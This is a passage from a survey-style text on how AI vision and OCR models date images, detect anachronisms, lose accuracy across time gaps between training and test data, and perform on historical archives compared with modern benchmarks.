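A model with this order can still date some kinds of object much more accurately than others. One of the best models had an MAE of about 2.6 years for both cars and mobile phones, 18 for ships and 33 for musical instruments. Cars and phones make up 87% of the dataset, so the overall results are weak evidence for how well models date slower-changing objects. The study also does not show which features of a picture determine where a model places it on the curve. A model could have a well-ordered timeline and still place a picture too early on it because the picture is grey.

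### When greyness conflicts with the true order

In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for this shortcut. They showed each model 1,200 pairs of colour photographs taken between 1952 and 2025 and asked which was earlier. They then repeated the question with only the earlier photograph converted to greyscale, and again with only the later one converted. The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

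| Model | Both in colour | Earlier one grey | Later one grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |
| Average of ten models | 70.9% | 84.5% | 47.3% |

Choosing the grey photograph is right in the middle condition and wrong in the last one. The difference between a model's two scores is therefore the minimum share of pairs in which it chose whichever photograph was grey, although the content had not changed. That minimum is 66% for InternVL, 30% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

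Most black-and-white photographs are old, so it is sensible for a model to guess an early date when nothing else in the picture reveals it. It is a fault when the model gives the lack of colour more weight than clearer evidence. The models relied on lack of colour least for electronics, where designs change quickly, and more for sports and politics.

Zhou and colleagues also prompted five of the smaller models to consider whether they would give the same answer if the colours were swapped. The average gap in accuracy between cases where greyness pointed to the right answer and cases where it was misleading fell from 48.5 to 27.5 points. About half of this reduction came from lower accuracy in the first group. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 72% in that group and stayed at about 56% where greyness was misleading, so the model relied less on colour but was no better at finding the earlier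 photograph when colour misled it.

When asked for the year of a single colour photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right 56% of the time, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.9 years. GPT-5.2 was exactly right 41% of the time, with an MAE of 3.6 years. Always answering 2012 would give an MAE of 9.9 years. But many of the photographs show World Cups, summits and other well-known events, so a model that recognises the event can recall its date.

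The models did much worse on Chinese artefacts from the Tang to the Qing dynasty. Zhou and colleagues scored their attempts to put four or five objects in order with Kendall's tau:

τ = 2(C − D) / (k(k − 1))

Here k is the number of objects, C the number of pairs in the right order, and D the number in the wrong order. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which was 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 50% for guessing. In one failure, a model assigned a blue-and-white Qing pot to the earlier Ming dynasty and gave as its reason that the technique peaked under the Ming. It picked the period most famous for this kind of pot and missed the details that distinguish Qing pots from Ming ones.

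### Temporal entanglement

Researchers can remove greyness because it is a property of the picture. Shortcuts that come from how museums build their collections are harder to isolate. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models* (Schneider and Bell, 2026) uses the term temporal entanglement for cases where a model appears to have learned when objects were made but has partly learned how institutions selected, preserved, catalogued and digitised them.

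Suppose a museum photographed its 16th-century drawings on a grey background and its 19th-century drawings, years later, on a white one. A model could date the drawings from the background and score well on others from the same museum, but it would fail on a drawing from elsewhere. Selection can have a similar effect. If museums mostly kept religious paintings from one century and portraits from another, a model may learn to date paintings by subject and misdate portraits that museums did not collect.

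Schneider and Bell tested how well the period of an artwork can be estimated from its image, using 6,000 works from 1401 to 2000 listed in Wikidata, split equally among half-centuries and among paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures. They trained an estimator on embeddings from several image models. With CLIP embeddings, its estimates were off by an average of 66 years, compared with 144 when it ignored the image. The estimator also gave a date range for each work, which contained the catalogue date about 80% of the time, as intended, but was on average 235 years wide.

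Another model, SigLIP2, dated 15th-century works an average of 87 years too late and 20th-century works an average of 69 years too early. Its errors were smaller for the centuries in between. An estimator with little information can limit its average error by giving a year near the middle of the range, and it would do so even if the collection were perfectly representative. This pattern alone is therefore not evidence of entanglement.

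The evidence for entanglement comes from individual works. The catalogue dates de Coxie's *Design for the Front of a Pulpit* to 1961, but the model dated it much earlier. Schneider and Bell suggest that the model was dating the religious subject and ornament, which belong to an older tradition. But the catalogue may be wrong and the model's date closer, because Coxie was the name of a family of Flemish artists active from the 16th to the early 18th century. Schneider and Bell did not trace the origin of each Wikidata date, and they treat the dates as working data.

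Schneider and Bell also found that the model often seemed to place objects from outside Europe in a European chronology. They chose these examples to illustrate possible biases, so we cannot tell from them how common such errors are. Schneider and Bell also do not claim to have shown what causes the errors. A stronger test would be to train the estimator on images from some museums and test it on images from others, or to photograph the same objects again under different conditions. If the estimated dates changed with the photograph, the model could not have been relying on the object alone.

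### Indian artefacts from prehistory to the present

A model can miss an anachronism because it doesn't see the object, doesn't know when the object came into use, or doesn't use that knowledge in its answer. Each problem needs a different remedy, such as sharper images, more historical training data or a better prompt. As with modern phrases in imitated old letters, the cause is rarely clear from the final answer alone.

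*On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) introduced TAB-VLM, a test with 600 multiple-choice questions about 1,600 Indian artefacts. The models see only photographs of the objects. GPT-5.2 scored highest of ten models, with 58.7% overall.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the materials not yet available | 92.1% | 6.3% |
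| Name the period | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Find the object from a different period | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Pick the techniques already available | 56.0% | 6.3% |
| Find three objects from the same period | 45.2% | 10.0% |
| Put four objects in order | 37.2% | 4.2% |

The high score on materials shows that the model knows a good deal about the history of technology. The model could have earned that score without being able to date the objects, because a synthetic dye would be wrong for almost any of the older ones. Running the questions without the photographs would show how much the model relied on them.

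To put images in order, a model has to compare the objects themselves, and swapping two neighbours makes the whole answer wrong. Some errors suggest another shortcut, in which the models treated wear as a sign of age. GPT-5.2 placed a well-preserved Bronze Age seal after a weathered sculpture from the Classical period, although the seal is older. TAB-VLM cannot show whether a model missed the details of the seal's style, did not know which period they belong to, or knew but gave more weight to the wear.

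### Modern objects in old photographs

In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a model can see an object in a photograph and whether it can judge if the object belongs to the period. They began with 8,456 photographs from eight countries, taken between 1870 and 1929. After filtering these, they used Gemini models to choose and insert an object that was invented or widely adopted only after 1930, such as a golf cart, a helicopter or a drone. Two people checked each result for historical errors and visible signs of editing, which left 1,600 pairs of original and edited photographs.

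The models answered two yes-or-no questions about each photograph. The perception question was whether it contained the inserted object, and the consistency question was whether the scene was consistent with a given country and period. Park and colleagues then took the edited photographs in which a model had seen the object and calculated how often it rejected the scene. This excluded cases where a model accepted a scene because it had missed the modern object.

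A model could do well on this measure by rejecting every picture that looked edited. As a control, Park and colleagues made 572 more pictures in the same way, using objects that did belong to the period. The table gives the results for pictures in which the model detected the object.

| System | Rejected scenes with a modern object | Accepted scenes with a period object |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% | 93.5% |
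| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| People | 88.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 99.6% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 63.7% | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.8% | – |

The control shows that these four commercial models were not rejecting pictures simply because they had been edited, and that they made different kinds of mistake. GPT-4o accepted almost every scene with a period object, but also a quarter of those with a modern one, so it leaned towards calling scenes consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly often made both mistakes, rejecting scenes with period objects and accepting scenes with modern ones. Llama 3.2 was among the best at seeing the objects but among the worst at using them to judge whether a scene was consistent.

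Small differences in the table mean little because each model's score covers a different set of pictures, and a model that detects only the most obvious objects may be scored on easier scenes. Gemini models also helped to build the test, which could favour them. When Park and colleagues used an OpenAI tool to insert the objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash still had the highest scores, at 96% and 95%, but Gemini models had chosen the objects in that version too.

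A model that sees an anachronistic object and still accepts the scene may not know when the object came into use, or may fail to use that knowledge. On average, the 18 models rejected 60% of the scenes in which they had seen a helicopter but only 20% of those in which they had seen a traffic cone. Missing knowledge could plausibly explain some of the difference, since many people would be unsure when traffic cones came into use.

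Park and colleagues looked more closely at 84 pairs that at least four of six models had got wrong, although all six had recognised the inserted object when asked about it directly. They asked the models to give the evidence for each answer. The models mentioned the object in 165 of 175 correct answers but in only 28 of 329 wrong ones. GPT-4o mentioned it in none of its 60 wrong answers. The models seem to have ignored the object when judging the whole scene.

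Park and colleagues then revised the question to include the object's name and the period when it came into use. GPT-4o's share of correct pairs rose from 11% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 73% to 92%. Llama 3.2 stayed at 5%, so the missing date was not its main obstacle. The stronger models' gains are harder to explain because the added text both supplied a fact and drew attention to the object. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two effects. Naming the object without its date would be a simple way to do so.

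All the inserted objects are from after 1930 and most of the photographs are from before 1910, so the test does not cover subtler anachronisms, such as a hat that is ten years too modern. The test also gives the models the period and asks whether the scene fits. A cataloguer who only asks for a description may not be warned about an anachronism.

### Newer models and famous photographs

AnachroBench included no models released in 2026. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, on edited versions of famous photographs, film stills and artworks. One edit added a jet airliner to an American campaign print of 1900. The basic question was whether the image was authentic and why. A model scored only if it identified what the edit had changed or the fact the edit contradicted, so calling the image fake was not enough.

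Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 79.2% of the objects that did not belong, GPT-5.6 54.8% and Kimi K3 53.7%. The question did not mention history or give a period, and the models had to find the object themselves, so scores below the best in AnachroBench do not mean that these newer models are worse. When Bao and colleagues asked the models to check whether the people, objects and era were consistent with what they knew, GPT-5.6's score over all types of edit rose from 19.8% to 36.0%, but its accuracy on authentic images fell from 95.8% to 91.6%.

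The models did far worse when an edit inserted someone who could not have been present, such as the novelist Karl May, who died in 1912, into a scene from the 1942 film *Casablanca*. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 27.5% of these edits, and GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only 5.8%. Missing knowledge cannot explain most of the failures, because the three strongest models were right at least 80% of the time when Bao and colleagues asked in text alone whether the person could have been there. The models may not have recognised the faces. Some developers also train their models not to name people from their faces, which would also lower the scores.

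Another experiment gives the clearest evidence that a model can detect a difference and still not use it when judging a whole image. Bao and colleagues replaced famous people's faces in well-known photographs with invented ones. Shown only the faces, Kimi K3 could tell the original from the replacement in 55 of 119 cases. In 64% of those 55 cases, it still judged the full edited photograph authentic. It sometimes named the person whose face had been replaced.

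Bao and colleagues conclude that a familiar scene makes models rely on their memory of the original picture. To test this, they used photographs with an added person near the edge, cropped away most of the familiar scene, and gave the event and date in a caption. Kimi K3's average accuracy on edited and authentic pictures rose from 64% to 75%, and GPT-5.6's from 69% to 77%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 79%. Adding the caption without cropping lowered Kimi K3's accuracy to 61%.

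Cropping also makes the added person larger relative to the picture, so some of the gain could come from the person being easier to detect. Against this, 11 models that recognised fewer than half of the scenes gained almost nothing from the same crops. But these models hardly ever identified the added person under any condition, so the comparison is not conclusive. Most archival photographs are not famous, so a model is unlikely to remember an original version of them. This kind of error should therefore be rarer with archival photographs, although Mandela-Bench did not test ordinary photographs.

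## How accuracy changes as training and test data grow further apart in time

The age of an image or text can affect how well a model does a task, even when the task doesn't involve dates. To measure this effect, researchers train a model on material from some years, test it on material from others, and plot accuracy against the number of years between the training and test material.

### Time-split experiments

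Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t. The curve averages all the pairs of periods that are the same distance apart:

F(ℓ) = average over t of A(t, t + ℓ)

Here ℓ is the gap, and F(0) is the accuracy on new examples from the training period. A falling curve suggests that what the model learned is going out of date, but the curve can also fall because later material is harder. Suppose a model trained on the 1950s scores 95% on that decade and 80% on the 1970s. If a model trained on the 1970s scores only 85% on the 1970s, ten of the 15 percentage points lost come from harder material and five from the gap in time.

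Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) avoid this confusion in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* by keeping the test period fixed and changing the training period. Many other studies keep the model fixed and change the test period, so their results mix the two effects.

### A century of yearbook portraits

*A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known image dataset for testing this. It contains 37,921 front-facing student portraits from 1905 to 2013, taken from 949 scanned American high school yearbooks. The usual task is to classify each student as male or female. The labels come from software that sorted the faces by appearance and online workers who decided the difficult cases. Wrong labels are therefore most likely for students who did not look typically male or female, and such students may be more common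 in some decades than in others.

Women's hair changed from the finger waves of the 1930s to the "winged" flip of the 1960s and the perms of the 1980s, while men went on wearing suits. Smiles became much broader over the century, and women smiled more than men throughout. A model trained on early portraits could learn to associate broad smiles with women and then misclassify smiling men from later decades. The student population also changed, as the share of American 18-year-olds who finished high school rose from under 10% in the early 1900s to almost 50% by the end of the 1960s. Until the middle of the century, high schools left out most African Americans, especially in the South.

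For Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues dropped the few portraits from before 1930, trained models on those from before 1970 and tested them on later ones. With standard training, accuracy was 98.0% on unseen portraits from the training years. It averaged 79.5% over the later years and was 63.1% in the worst of them, where guessing would score about 50%. Twelve other training methods, many of them designed to cope with distribution shift, averaged between 76.7% and 84.3%. Most of these differences mean little, because accuracy across repeated runs of standard training had a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The results date from 2022 and concern models trained for this one task, so they are a poor guide to how well a current vision-language model would perform on it.

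The decline was also uneven. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, which distance in time cannot explain. Fashions may have moved back towards older styles, or the portraits from the early 1980s may be harder to classify.

Some of the lost accuracy is recoverable without newer portraits. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, retrained the last stage of Wild-Time models with a different weight for each past year. The weight for the year k steps back was:

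βₖ = α₁/K + α₂ · [k = 1] + α₃ · θᵏ⁻¹ / (1 + θ + … + θᴷ⁻¹)

K is the number of past years. The first term weights all of them equally, the second adds weight to the most recent year, and the third gives steadily less weight to older years. The α values add up to 1, and a search on the training data sets them and θ. Average accuracy after 1970 rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for standard training, and also rose for nine of the ten other methods. Accuracy within the training years was 98%, so most of the gap remained.

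Time appears to matter much less when the data is split differently. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) sorted yearbook portraits by date into four groups of 5,062 and always tested on the newest. Accuracy was 76.1% after training on the oldest group, 76.5% after training on the second and 78.2% after training on the third. Moving the training data two groups closer to the test data therefore gained only about two points. Their model used an image encoder already trained on ordinary modern photographs, and only the classifier was trained on the yearbooks. They did not train a model on the newest group, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 22% error comes from the gap in time.

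### Which designs decline least

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (July 2026) compared many model designs on yearbook portraits, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025. They trained each model on all the data up to a cutoff date, tested it on every period, and repeated this for each possible cutoff.

For the portraits, Holzinger and Colletti trained four kinds of network from scratch. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the picture as a plain list of pixels. Convolutional networks (CNNs) detect small local patterns anywhere in the picture, and ResNets are a deeper variant of CNNs. Vision transformers (ViTs) compare patches of the picture with one another. Holzinger and Colletti also tested nine pretrained encoders, including CLIP, by freezing each encoder and training only a simple classifier on top.

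The table gives a selection of results. The second column is the average accuracy on the last year of training, and the third is the average on all later years. The last column shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained in those later years, assuming that guessing is 50% accurate.

| Model | Last training year | Later years | Points lost | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
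| MLP, small | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 63% |
| DINOv3, pretrained | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |
| ViT, large | 68.3% | 60.3% | 8.0 | 56% |
| CLIP, pretrained | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 61% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 69% |
| CNN, large | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 68% |
| ResNet, large | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 65% |

The small MLP lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, and the CNNs and ResNets lost the most. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features each design picks out. In their view, the details that best separate men from women in one period, such as those around the eyes, are also the first to change. But a model that scores 69% on a two-way choice has much less room to fall before it reaches chance than one that scores 93%. The large CNN was among the steadiest models in how much of its advantage over chance it kept, and it was still the most accurate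 on later years.

The averages also give more weight to some cutoffs than others. A model trained up to 1905 contributes scores for more than a hundred later years, while one trained up to 2012 contributes a single score. About three-quarters of the later-year scores therefore come from the earlier half of the cutoffs, when the models had seen fewer portraits, whereas the average accuracy on the last training year weights every cutoff equally. If models improved with more data, the average loss would therefore be positive even if time itself did no harm.

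The ranking is different at single cutoffs. Among models trained on data up to 1944, the pretrained encoders lost an average of 21.4 points on later years and the CNNs lost 16.7. Models trained on data up to 1978 mostly did better on later years than on 1978, with the large CNN rising from 85.9% to 91.4%. This fits the uneven decline in Wild-Time and suggests that some portraits from around the 1970s are hard even for models trained on that period.

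Accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing at the widest gaps between training and test data. However, only models trained up to the first few years of the collection can be tested across gaps of nearly a century. Those trained up to 1905 scored just 40% to 70% even on portraits from 1905, so their low accuracy at the widest gaps can't be attributed to the gap alone.

No model was clearly best across the two text tasks either. On the reviews, models predicted the star rating and were scored by average squared error, with each rating counting equally. The pretrained language encoder DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest, with its error rising from 0.806 to 0.849. The error of a small recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, rose more steeply, from 0.681 to 0.797, but was still lower at the end. On the preprints, which models sorted into subjects, the four kinds of network trained for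 the task started at 97% to 98% and each lost about three points. DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points, among the largest drops.

### Harder data or failure to adapt

If late-1970s portraits are hard for every model, a fair measure should take that into account. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, proposed one, the Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS). It divides a model's accuracy on the n periods after its training by the accuracy of reference models, which use the same method but have trained on each of those periods:

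TAS(t) = [A(t, t+1) + … + A(t, t+n)] / [A(t+1, t+1) + … + A(t+n, t+n)]

A TAS of 100% means that training on the newer material would not have helped. Around 1970, one method was about 99% accurate on yearbook portraits from its training period and 77% accurate on later ones, yet its TAS was about 90%. The reference models must therefore have averaged about 86% on the later portraits. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from the later portraits being harder even for a model trained on their own period, and nine came from the method's failure to adapt.

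The TAS of 90% overstates how much performance the model kept, because the ratio includes answers that would be correct by chance. With a reference accuracy of 86%, random guessing between two options would score a TAS of 58%. If only accuracy above 50% counts, the model kept about three-quarters of the reference performance.

The method in this example learns image features without labels and combines them with a classifier designed for a continuous stream of data. Standard training adapted much worse in its worst case, with a TAS of 73.1%. Standard training's accuracy on later years never fell below 70.3%, so the reference models in that case must have scored at least 96%. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from failure to adapt, since training on the right period would have removed nearly all the errors.

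The score is not enough to tell why the reference models do badly. The portraits may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, or there may be too few from the period to train a good reference model. The remainder is only the difficulty for one method with the available training data, although Iovine and colleagues describe it as intrinsic.

TAS can still show weaknesses that ordinary accuracy does not. On satellite pictures taken over several years, the same feature-learning method had the best accuracy within the training period, at 32.8%, but a TAS of only 63%. A method that updated a single model year by year had nearly the same accuracy, 32.5%, and a TAS of 76%.

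### Temporal misalignment in language models

Researchers who work on text call the mismatch between training and test dates temporal misalignment. *Mind the Gap* (2021) used one test set of text from 2018 and 2019 to compare models trained on older and older text. The eleven training sets were equal in size, and each ended six months earlier than the one before, back to September 2012. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, kept rising as the training text got older. The test text and the amount of training text stayed the same, so neither can explain the rise.

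Luu and colleagues measured how a time gap between training and test data affects performance on eight tasks, mostly with GPT-2. The loss per year varied about thirtyfold between tasks. F1 fell by 7.7 points for each year of gap when the model classified politicians' tweets as Republican or Democratic, but by 0.26 points when it predicted the star ratings of restaurant reviews. These rates cannot hold over the long gaps common in archival work. At 7.7 points a year, a model that started at 91% would reach zero in about twelve years, and even random guessing would score higher than that.

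Further training on unlabelled text from the target period helped little. A model fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2015 scored 48.4% on tweets from 2020, and 50.8% if it was first trained on other, unlabelled tweets from 2020. A model fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2020 scored 78.0%. In a task on terms in computer science abstracts, further training on unlabelled papers raised the score on recent abstracts from 57.2% to about 66%, but papers from before 2000 helped almost as much as papers from the same period as the abstracts, so the gain came mostly from the papers' subject matter rather than their date.

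*Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models of three sizes on each year of several collections and tested them on the other years. Performance declined roughly linearly as the gap between training and test years grew. In monthly tests on news text, however, a model tuned on one month did relatively well on the same month of other years, so it can do better on text from twelve months away than on text from six.

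*Temporal Generalization* (2025) examined methods that try to keep models accurate over time by predicting their future parameters, either by interpolating between earlier versions or extrapolating from them. Across several datasets, none was consistently better than using the most recent model. The paper concludes that progress depends on stating how the data are expected to change, because no algorithm can determine this for every case.

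### From the present back to the past

Nearly all these experiments train models on older material and test them on later material. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) even builds this order into its definition of "temporal degeneration" as the decline in a model's performance after its release. Archives have the opposite problem, because they use models trained on recent data to process old documents.

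The tests in *Drift Happens* include earlier years, but those years were also in the training data, so the tests measure how well a model retains what it has learned rather than its performance on an unfamiliar period. A true backward test must exclude the older period from the training data. Luu and colleagues ran such tests, as did Ovcharov (2026) in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Ovcharov trained models to predict whether Ukrainian courts had granted a claim, granted part of it or dismissed it, using separate sets of decisions from before the war, from 2014 to 2021, and from the full-scale invasion onwards.

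Each figure in the table compares two models on the same test period. It is the F1 of the model trained on that period minus the F1 of the model trained on the other period, so a negative number means the model trained on the other period did better.

| Task | Periods | Loss forwards, on newer data | Loss backwards, on older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician's tweet | 2015 and 2020 | 29.6 | 45.6 |
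| Type of scientific term | 1980–1999 and 2010–2016 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| Court decisions, smaller model | 2008–2013 and 2022–2026 | 13.4 | −2.1 |
| Court decisions, larger model | 2008–2013 and 2022–2026 | 18.1 | −0.4 |

Accuracy changes differently depending on whether the test data is older or newer than the training data, and neither direction is always easier. Ovcharov suggests that legal language is additive, meaning that new laws join the old ones without replacing most of them. A model trained on recent decisions has therefore seen much of the older law, while one trained only on prewar decisions has never seen a rule about martial law. The scientific terms may follow the same pattern, since new papers still use many old concepts.

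The tweets showed the opposite pattern. Political topics change quickly, and the balance of the parties also reversed, from more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015 to the opposite by 2020. A model that has learned to favour the more common party will therefore make errors whether it is tested on later or earlier tweets. Both misaligned models scored below 50%, no better than guessing, so much of the difference between the two losses reflects how well the models did on their own years.

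Ovcharov reports a much larger asymmetry for the courts, because the study compares one model's scores on different periods and the wartime decisions were harder for every model. The smaller model's forward and backward losses differ by 29.3 points on that measure, but by 15.5 when the test period stays the same. The choice of measure also affects a second finding, that pretraining on legal text makes models more robust. On the fairer comparison, which keeps the test period the same, the smaller legal model lost more going forwards than its general counterpart (18.4 points against 13.4), but the larger legal model lost less than its counterpart (14.2 against 18.1).

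The result for the courts also has weaknesses. The pre-war training set was smaller and less evenly balanced between outcomes, which may have made the models trained on it less accurate. An older method based on word counts beat all the neural models when the training and test data came from the same period, so the neural models are not the best available method for analyzing Ukrainian judgments.

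The idea of additive language gives a reasonable way to predict how models will perform on archival material. A model trained on recent data should lose little accuracy on older material that survives in newer sources, such as famous events, reprinted books and words that have kept their meaning. It should lose far more on things that have dropped out of use, such as scribal abbreviations, Gothic handwriting or the tones of a blue-sensitive photographic plate. Adding recent text to the training data won't teach a model a letterform that nobody writes any more. A web-trained model also has an advantage over the models in these experiments, because its training data include some old material.

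None of the backward tests covers more than a few decades. The closest to a longer one is the common-sense test reworded in pre-1800 style. Qwen3-4B was less accurate on the reworded version, but the wording was a modern imitation of old prose.

The yearbook portraits would allow a better test with real material. Researchers could reverse Wild-Time's split by training a model on portraits from after 1970, testing it on earlier ones, and comparing it with a model trained on the earlier portraits. If the later portraits are more varied, as the difficulties around the 1970s suggest, the drop in accuracy may well be smaller than the 18 points Yao and colleagues found when they trained on earlier portraits and tested on later ones.

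## What scores on modern benchmarks establish about archives

Few archives have an experiment that measures how a model's accuracy changes with the age of their own documents. They usually choose a model by its scores on public benchmarks, which consist mostly of modern material. The reasoning runs like this:

1. The model scores highly on a benchmark.
2. The benchmark represents the archive's task, or includes distribution shifts like those the archive would bring.
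3. So the model will work on the archive's material.

A modern benchmark score supports a conclusion about a model's accuracy on an archive only if the score measures accurate reading and the model had not already learned the answers. If the benchmark does not represent the archive, accuracy on modern material must also predict accuracy on old material.

### What the main benchmarks contain

Beyene and Dancy surveyed how researchers evaluate OCR systems, following PRISMA, a set of rules for reporting how a review finds and selects studies. They searched for papers published between 2006 and 2025, found 80, and screened the 78 left after removing duplicates. They also tabulated 13 systems and seven benchmarks.

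The survey's eighty papers are too few, for two decades of a busy field, to show how rare historical tests are. Its list of benchmarks also leaves out CHURRO's dataset, which is entirely historical. Its descriptions of well-known benchmarks are more useful, and the table combines them with test counts from *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025), which introduced olmOCR-Bench.

| Benchmark | Size | Main contents | Historical material |
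|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | 11,500 images | Scientific notation, text in photographs of everyday scenes | No category of its own |
| OmniDocBench | 1,355 PDFs | Academic papers, slides and books | None, modern documents only |
| olmOCR-Bench | 1,402 PDFs | Formulas, tables, pages with several columns | 14% of 7,010 tests |

Of the seven benchmarks in the survey's table, only one, for classical Arabic texts, is mainly historical.

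Good results on the pages that OmniDocBench labels as blurred, rotated or watermarked may not show that a model can cope with damage. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Classifiers that coped well with artificial noise, blur or fog often did no better than expected on new, unedited photographs. This evidence comes from photographs, but it is far broader than the single newspaper page that Beyene and Dancy use to make the same argument.

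That page comes from *The Weekly Advocate*, an African American newspaper published in New York in 1837. Beyene and Dancy chose the Black press because benchmarks leave it out, although much of it survives. The Library of Congress's newspaper site alone has 344 African American titles. Earlier OCR of these collections had an average error rate of 18%. Beyene and Dancy found that Tesseract merged columns, Surya got stuck repeating strings of characters, and olmOCR 2 replaced names with more probable words. They had no ground truth for the page, so they could not calculate error rates. The case still shows that a system with a leading benchmark score can fail badly on a real newspaper.

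Beyene and Dancy also write that a model could scramble a page's columns and keep a perfect character error rate (CER). This is true of tests that score each line separately, which is how researchers usually evaluate historical datasets, according to Boillet and colleagues. Such tests would miss Tesseract's mistake. When a test scores the whole page, however, swapping two columns can push the CER close to 100%.

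### olmOCR 2's scores on old scans

Beyene and Dancy report that olmOCR 2's accuracy drops from 82.3% on old mathematics scans to 47.7% on general historical scans. Both figures appear in *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025), where each is the share of pass-or-fail tests that the model passed, not an accuracy in the usual sense. The two sets of tests also cover different tasks.

The 458 mathematics tests use pages from old textbooks, and each checks whether the output contains a particular formula. The other 526 use historical letters and typewritten documents from the Library of Congress. Of these, 279 check that a passage is present, 177 check that two passages are in the right order, and 70 check that something is absent, such as a page header. Both sets of documents are old, so the 35-point gap does not measure the effect of age.

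It is fairer to compare formulas in old textbooks with formulas in recent mathematics papers, where olmOCR 2 passed 83.0% of tests. Age seems to make almost no difference for printed formulas, so the letters are most likely harder because of the handwriting.

A model with a pass rate of 47.7% may still have transcribed far more than half the text correctly, because each presence test checks a whole passage, typically one to three sentences long. If a model had an independent 0.5% chance of getting each character wrong, its CER would be excellent, but it would transcribe a 150-character passage perfectly only 47% of the time (0.995¹⁵⁰). olmOCR-Bench allows approximate matches, so the true CER on these letters is probably well above 0.5%, but nobody can work it out from the pass rate.

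olmOCR's developers wanted clean text for training language models, so a transcript fails an absence test if it keeps certain headers or footers. A flawless transcript of everything on the page could fail all 70 of these tests and score only 86.7% on the old scans, even though an archive that wants the letterhead would prefer it.

olmOCR 2's headline score of 82.4% says even less about historical letters, because it is the average of eight categories and the old scans are only one of them. If the model had failed every test on the old scans, it would still have scored about 76%, level with a rival program called Marker. Overall scores can also end up in the wrong place. In Beyene and Dancy's table, Qwen2.5-VL has 65.5% in the column for historical scans, but in Poznanski and colleagues' results that is the model's score on the whole benchmark.

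### A tie on modern handwriting

Two collections in METATR, the benchmark of 29 languages, show how much two apparently equal systems can differ. IAM, a standard test for more than two decades, contains modern English handwriting. HORAE contains medieval books of hours, which are Latin prayer books. The table gives the CERs on both collections for eight of the 16 systems that Boillet and colleagues tested.

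| System | IAM | HORAE |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Layout | 3.9% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Mistral AI medium | 4.1% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.5% | 52.6% |
| LightOnOCR-2 | 5.8% | 388.0% |
| CHURRO | 6.5% | 24.7% |

On IAM, the error rates of Gemini 3 Pro and Azure Layout, Microsoft's document-reading service, differ by one character in a thousand. On HORAE, Azure Layout's error rate is almost seven times Gemini's. An archive that saw only the IAM scores would have good reason to choose Azure Layout, which took 0.8 seconds per 100 words in a small speed test, while Gemini took 10.3.

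The collections differ in layout as well as in the age of the handwriting. METATR takes single paragraphs from IAM but whole pages from HORAE, so Azure Layout might have struggled with the layout rather than the script. Other results in METATR suggest that layout is unlikely to be the main cause. On whole pages of modern French letters, Azure Layout did slightly better than Gemini, with a CER of 2.6% against 3.9%. On single paragraphs from French parish and civil records of 1600–1800, it did far worse than Gemini, with a CER of 41.6% against 10.2%.

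With ten images per collection, a gap of 42 points is large enough to take seriously, but another ten paragraphs could easily change the order of the systems on IAM. Across the eight systems, the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.26, where 1 means the same order in both.

A system can also score poorly on a modern benchmark and still read some historical pages accurately. PeroOCR, an academic system designed for historical documents, had a character error rate (CER) of 67.6% on IAM but 0.9% on the Czech pages from CHURRO's dataset, the lowest of all 16 systems.

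### Effective robustness

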